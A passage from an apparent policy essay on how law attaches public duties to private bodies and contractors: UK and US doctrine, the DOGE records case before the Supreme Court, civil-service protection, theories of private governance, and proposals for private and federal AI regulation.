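British law imposes some duties on private bodies because of the functions they perform. In the *Datafin* case of 1987, the Court of Appeal held that judges could review decisions of the Takeover Panel, a private body that policed company takeovers, even though no statute had given it any power. The Human Rights Act 1998 also binds private bodies when they exercise "functions of a public nature".

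It is difficult to decide which functions are public. In 2007 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, heard the case of an 84-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whose private care home wanted her to leave. Her council paid for her place. The judges held by three votes to two that the home was not performing a public function, so she couldn't use the Human Rights Act against it. Parliament reversed the rule for publicly arranged residential care the next year.

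British law on public records still depends mostly on an organization's legal status. The law covers a company only if ministers designate it, as they did in 2011 with UCAS, the charity that handles university applications. The public can also request information that a contractor holds on a public authority's behalf. Britain's approach covers more private administrators than America's, but a company may not know which duties it has until a court rules.

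### Work that only government employees may do

American agencies may not contract out inherently governmental functions. A 1998 statute defines these as work "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must do it. The White House procurement office's 2011 guidance gives examples such as commanding troops, conducting foreign relations and choosing whom to hire for federal jobs. The ban itself is mainly in procurement regulations and guidance, which are easier to change than the statutory definition. The Trump administration began rewriting the regulations in 2025.

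The rule restricts decisions much more than the work that leads up to them. A contractor may usually analyse the options, draft a regulation or help to assess another contractor, provided that an official makes the final choice. Under the 2011 guidance, agencies should watch such work closely and keep enough staff to do so, but an agency that has lost its experts may be unable to comply. The contractor then effectively controls decisions that officials still formally make.

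Congress can also make exceptions to the rule. A 2015 law requires the IRS to pass some overdue tax debts to private collectors, although collecting taxes is one of the oldest state functions. The rule covers only contracts, so it did not restrain DOGE's staff, who were government employees. A person harmed by a breach also has little chance of enforcing the rule in court, since procurement law mainly allows challenges from companies that lost the bidding.

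### Laws that give power to private parties

Judges can strike down a law that gives private parties power to regulate others. In the leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court ruled against a law that gave coal producers power over their rivals' wages and hours. The Court did not strike down another federal law on this ground in the nine decades up to its 2025 ruling on the telephone fund. The doctrine is so narrow because, as that ruling shows, an agency's power to approve a private body's proposals can be enough to make the arrangement lawful, even if the agency approves all of them.

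This test is harder to apply to punishment, because a private body may act before the agency has approved anything. In 2020 Congress put a private authority in charge of safety and drug rules in horse racing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves the authority's rules, but the authority itself investigates and penalises people, and the FTC reviews penalties afterwards. One federal appeals court held those enforcement powers unconstitutional in 2024, while two others had let them stand. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider in light of the telephone ruling.

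In 2024, an appeals court in Washington paid more attention to timing when it considered whether FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, could expel a firm called Alpine Securities. The court held that FINRA probably could not do so until a government agency had reviewed the decision, because expulsion might put Alpine out of business before the review finished. Requiring review before expulsion addresses the private body's advantage of acting first much better than asking whether an agency makes the final decision.

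These cases would do little to limit a supplier whose power comes from the government's dependence on it. No statute gave SpaceX authority over military launches, so a judge has no delegation to strike down.

### When private conduct counts as the state's

The US Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a company can usually restrict speech or refuse someone a hearing without violating it. The main exception comes from *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). A state court had convicted Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, of trespass after she refused to stop handing out religious literature on a sidewalk in Chickasaw, Alabama, a town owned entirely by a shipbuilding company. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because a company that ran a whole town had to respect people's freedom of speech and religion there.

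The Court has kept this exception narrow. *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck* (2019) involved a non-profit, chosen by New York City to run public access television, that suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it. The Court held, five to four, that the non-profit was not a state actor, because governments have not traditionally and exclusively run such channels. The dissenters thought this was the wrong question. In their view, the city owed the public an open channel, and the non-profit took on that duty when it took over running the channels.

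Very few functions pass the majority's test. Running an election does, but schooling, health care, electricity and insurance generally don't, because private firms have long provided them. In 1999 the Court applied similar reasoning to insurers that withheld payment for injured workers' treatment while reviewers decided whether the treatment was necessary. The Court held that the insurers were not acting as the state, even though Pennsylvania had authorised the practice.

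Courts can also hold a company to constitutional duties on other grounds, for instance that the government ordered the conduct. Under *West v. Atkins* (1988), a private doctor whom a state hires to treat its prisoners is a state actor, because the state owes prisoners care and they can't get it elsewhere. That reasoning would fit a firm that decides claims for government benefits, and it is closer to the dissent in *Halleck* than to the majority's historical test.

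AI complicates all three limits. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that the law on delegation and fair procedure presupposes human decision-makers. The humanities case suggests that courts can sometimes still assign responsibility when officials use AI, since Judge McMahon held the government responsible for choices that DOGE's staff had made with ChatGPT. That would be harder if an AI system settled thousands of claims without anyone reading its answers.

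### The DOGE records case

The gap between DOGE's legal form and its practical power is now before the Supreme Court in a dispute over its records. In January 2025 the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) asked DOGE for documents including its staff's financial disclosures and its communications with federal agencies. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers agencies, which it expressly defines to include the Executive Office of the President, where DOGE is based. But in 1980 the Supreme Court exempted units in that office "whose sole function is to advise and assist the President".

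Courts ask whether a unit has "substantial independent authority". The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., looks at how closely the unit works with the president, what power the president has delegated to it, and whether it has its own structure.

Judge Christopher Cooper decided in March 2025 that DOGE was probably an agency. He pointed out that Trump's first order referred to implementing an agenda, not just advising on it. DOGE's acting head, Amy Gleason, then stated under oath that it had no control over the DOGE teams inside agencies. Cooper thought this conflicted with public evidence, so he let CREW question the government and demand some documents before making a final decision.

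The Supreme Court told the lower courts to narrow his order that June, because an entity's status "cannot turn on the entity's ability to persuade". CREW dropped every question about DOGE's recommendations, and the appeals court allowed the remaining questions. The government appealed again. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case on 13 October 2026 (Kunzelman, 2026, *Supreme Court agrees to hear watchdog lawsuit seeking records*).

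The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that whether a unit is an agency depends only on its legal authority. On this view, a judge needs to read only the president's orders, which the petition says give DOGE a purely advisory role. If influence counted, the petition objects, a unit could be an agency one year and not the next. It also argues that it would be perverse for CREW to get much of the information it wants just to find out whether it is entitled to any. Its main precedent is a 2004 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy policy group, in which the Supreme Court told judges to be cautious about investigating presidential advisers.

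CREW's *Brief in Opposition for Respondent Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington* (2026) distinguishes recommendations, which an agency can ignore, from directives, which it has to follow. Evidence of directives would therefore show authority and not just persuasion. CREW warns that a president could escape FOIA by delegating power in an unpublished memo or by writing deliberately vague orders. It also cites McMahon's finding that DOGE, not the humanities agency's acting chair, decided which grants to cancel. The Campaign Legal Center's *Demanding Transparency from DOGE* describes a supporting brief from scholars who want courts to examine what DOGE actually does.

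Under the government's test, a unit that seizes power would remain exempt from FOIA because nobody gave it that power. The public would therefore learn the least about the most unlawful conduct. Internal documents can be important evidence of such conduct, and McMahon's ruling against DOGE depended on them.

The concern about burdening advisers is more persuasive. Cooper called the line between a recommendation and a directive blurry, and presidents need candid advice. But CREW's remaining investigation is fairly small. The government would have to answer nine written questions, confirm or deny six statements, hand over some documents and let CREW question Gleason and one other witness. It could still refuse to reveal particular conversations by claiming a legal privilege.

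Law360's *High Court To Consider DOGE FOIA Dispute* points out that the Court is reviewing the order that allowed this investigation. The Court may therefore rule without deciding whether DOGE is an agency. But if it decides that only written legal authority matters, CREW's case would become much harder to win, and later presidents could design powerful White House units that FOIA doesn't cover.

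Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can begin requesting such a unit's records five years after a president leaves office, which would be January 2034 if Trump completes his term. That may be soon enough for historians, but a researcher who lost a grant in 2025 needs the evidence while a court can still provide a remedy.

### Officials who can refuse

Records help people challenge a decision after it is made, but an official who refuses to carry it out may stop it from taking effect. For much of the nineteenth century, federal employees had little protection if they refused, because jobs changed hands when a new party took power. The Pendleton Act of 1883 began to replace that system. Under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, an agency can remove most established employees only for a reason that promotes "the efficiency of the service", and only after giving them notice and a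 chance to reply.

The Trump administration has argued that some of these limits are unconstitutional. In July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York with nearly ten years' service and excellent reviews. The department's email cited only the president's power under Article II of the Constitution. She alleged that she was fired because of her father, James Comey, the former FBI director and a longtime opponent of Trump. Government lawyers replied that prosecutors exercise the president's power, so Congress cannot restrict their removal.

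On 26 October 2026, federal judge Jesse Furman ruled for Comey in *Opinion and Order* (2026). He held that the dismissal plainly broke the 1978 law, and that nearly two centuries of Supreme Court precedent let Congress limit the removal of lower-ranking officers. The government had relied on recent Supreme Court decisions about presidential power, but Furman thought they did not overturn the older precedents and added that a lower court could not do so. A higher court may disagree.

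Comey's dismissal involved no private actor, but the same protection matters in cases that do. The states that sued DOGE say that officials at the Treasury and USAID who resisted its staff were soon on leave. An employee who can insist on a written reason and a hearing can refuse more easily than one who can be fired by email.

The remedy is still slow, as Furman ruled 15 months after Comey's dismissal, long after someone else had taken over her cases. He awarded her back pay only up to 20 December 2025, because he inferred that she had accepted another job on that date. The law also doesn't protect political appointees such as Michael McDonald, the humanities agency's acting chair, or most employees in their first year or two. In 2025 the administration proposed moving about 50,000 policy-related jobs into a category with far weaker protection.

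The administration's supporters are right that strong job protection has a drawback. Voters elect a president to change policy, and employees who dislike the policy may delay it or do the work badly. The 1978 law allows an agency to dismiss them for that, but managers often find the procedure too slow to be worth using.

### Can a private administrator rule legitimately?

Civil-service protection is central to *Constitutional Coup* (2017) by the legal scholar Jon Michaels. He argues that modern agencies have their own separation of powers, in which political appointees set the direction, career employees can resist them without losing their jobs, and members of the public can comment and sue. Contractors upset this balance because they have little reason to resist the appointees who award the next contract. Bain's work at South Africa's tax authority fits this argument well.

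Paul Verkuil, an administrative law scholar, reaches a similar conclusion from the Constitution's text. In *Outsourcing Sovereignty* (2007), he argues that people given power by the Constitution must exercise it themselves and may not pass important decisions to people who take no oath of office. He also recommends hiring more skilled officials, because the government needs them to supervise the contractors it keeps.

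In *The Privatized State* (2020), the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli objects to private administration even when it is done well. She starts from Immanuel Kant's idea that nobody has a natural right to impose their own judgement on anyone else. A state can legitimately do so only when its agents act in the name of everyone it governs, under a mandate and within a shared system of public rules. A company that decides who qualifies for welfare has to interpret vague rules, and in doing so it imposes a private judgement on the applicant, which on this view wrongs the applicant even if the company is fair.

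Public officials also use their own judgement, so it isn't obvious why a government salary should matter so much. Cordelli answers that a well-run civil service ties each official's choices to common rules, training and supervision. That seems true of good agencies, but DOGE's staff were public employees and had almost none of these. Her conditions are therefore better understood as a test of how people govern than of who pays them. A contractor bound by the same rules and appeals as an official might come close to passing, though Cordelli would be more sceptical.

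Defenders of private governance often use examples of people who chose it. In *Private Governance* (2015), the economist Edward Stringham describes how stockbrokers in eighteenth-century London, who traded in coffeehouses and could not enforce many of their contracts in court, made their own rules and excluded defaulters. He argues that such clubs can create order more cheaply than a state, and that competition disciplines them because members can leave. This argument works well for a stock exchange but hardly applies to a pensioner whose payments come through a single contractor.

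### Private regulators for AI

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, proposes a way to bring competition into the regulation of AI companies. The government would authorise several private bodies to oversee developers, and a developer could choose to join one. If that body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, people could not sue the developer for injuries that customers caused by misusing its models.

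Ball doubts that a single government regulator could keep up with the technology. Rules that apply to models above a fixed size go out of date quickly, and he prefers oversight of whole companies, including their internal research and unreleased models. Several oversight bodies could try different methods and compete on cost and quality. He accepts that they might also compete by being lenient, and his proposal includes safeguards against that.

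The scheme would probably survive a challenge under *Carter Coal*, since joining is voluntary and the government would supervise the private bodies. But it would also affect people who never joined. Someone who loses their savings because a criminal misused a certified model would lose the right to sue the developer. A defender could reply that such lawsuits are already hard to win, so victims would give up little in exchange for safer models. Whether that is a fair trade depends on how much safer certification makes the models, which nobody has tested.

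The government would also need enough expertise to notice when a private body had become too lenient. Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent, because banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball turns to private bodies partly because government lacks the necessary speed and skill, but the same shortcomings may make it hard for government to supervise them. The supervising agency would have to hire technical staff before the government relied on private bodies.

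### Duties that follow the function

Schaake's proposal to extend public accountability laws to technology companies is one example of a broader kind of reform that would attach duties to a task, whoever performs it. Florida's public records law already does this by covering private businesses that act on behalf of a public agency. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a bill to apply FOIA to private prisons that hold federal prisoners, but it has never passed.

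Applying every public duty to every contractor would be wasteful. For example, the public doesn't need to see the private finances of someone who paves roads. The duties could start when a person or company decides what individuals are entitled to, controls public payments or may use force. That person or company would then have to keep records open to the public, give reasons for decisions, stay out of decisions that affect their own finances, and offer an appeal to someone independent.

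Disclosure rules would require a Medicare claims reviewer to publish denial rates and let outsiders check a sample of files. They would also require a White House adviser who could stop an agency's payments to make public financial disclosures from the first day, whatever the job title. Companies would object that disclosure exposes trade secrets, and sometimes they would be right. But a court or regulator could examine such material privately, so the objection doesn't justify exempting the whole task from disclosure. Firms would charge more for the extra work, and some small ones might stop bidding.

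Congress is considering a different kind of rule for advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three major proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
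|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, and makes developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended |

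The SAFE AI Act would do the most to reduce the shortage of information inside government, because its evaluators could see systems before the public did, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act gives officials the strongest control over releases, which a president could use against a company that had refused an unrelated demand. After the Anthropic dispute, that risk is a serious reason to require published criteria and quick court review.

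These proposals regulate AI companies as makers of a dangerous product. They are not designed for a company that uses a fairly ordinary model to perform a state function. If such a company stopped someone's benefits, that person would still depend on the patchwork of rules for contractors.

None of the three is law. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals, which makes quick passage less likely. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
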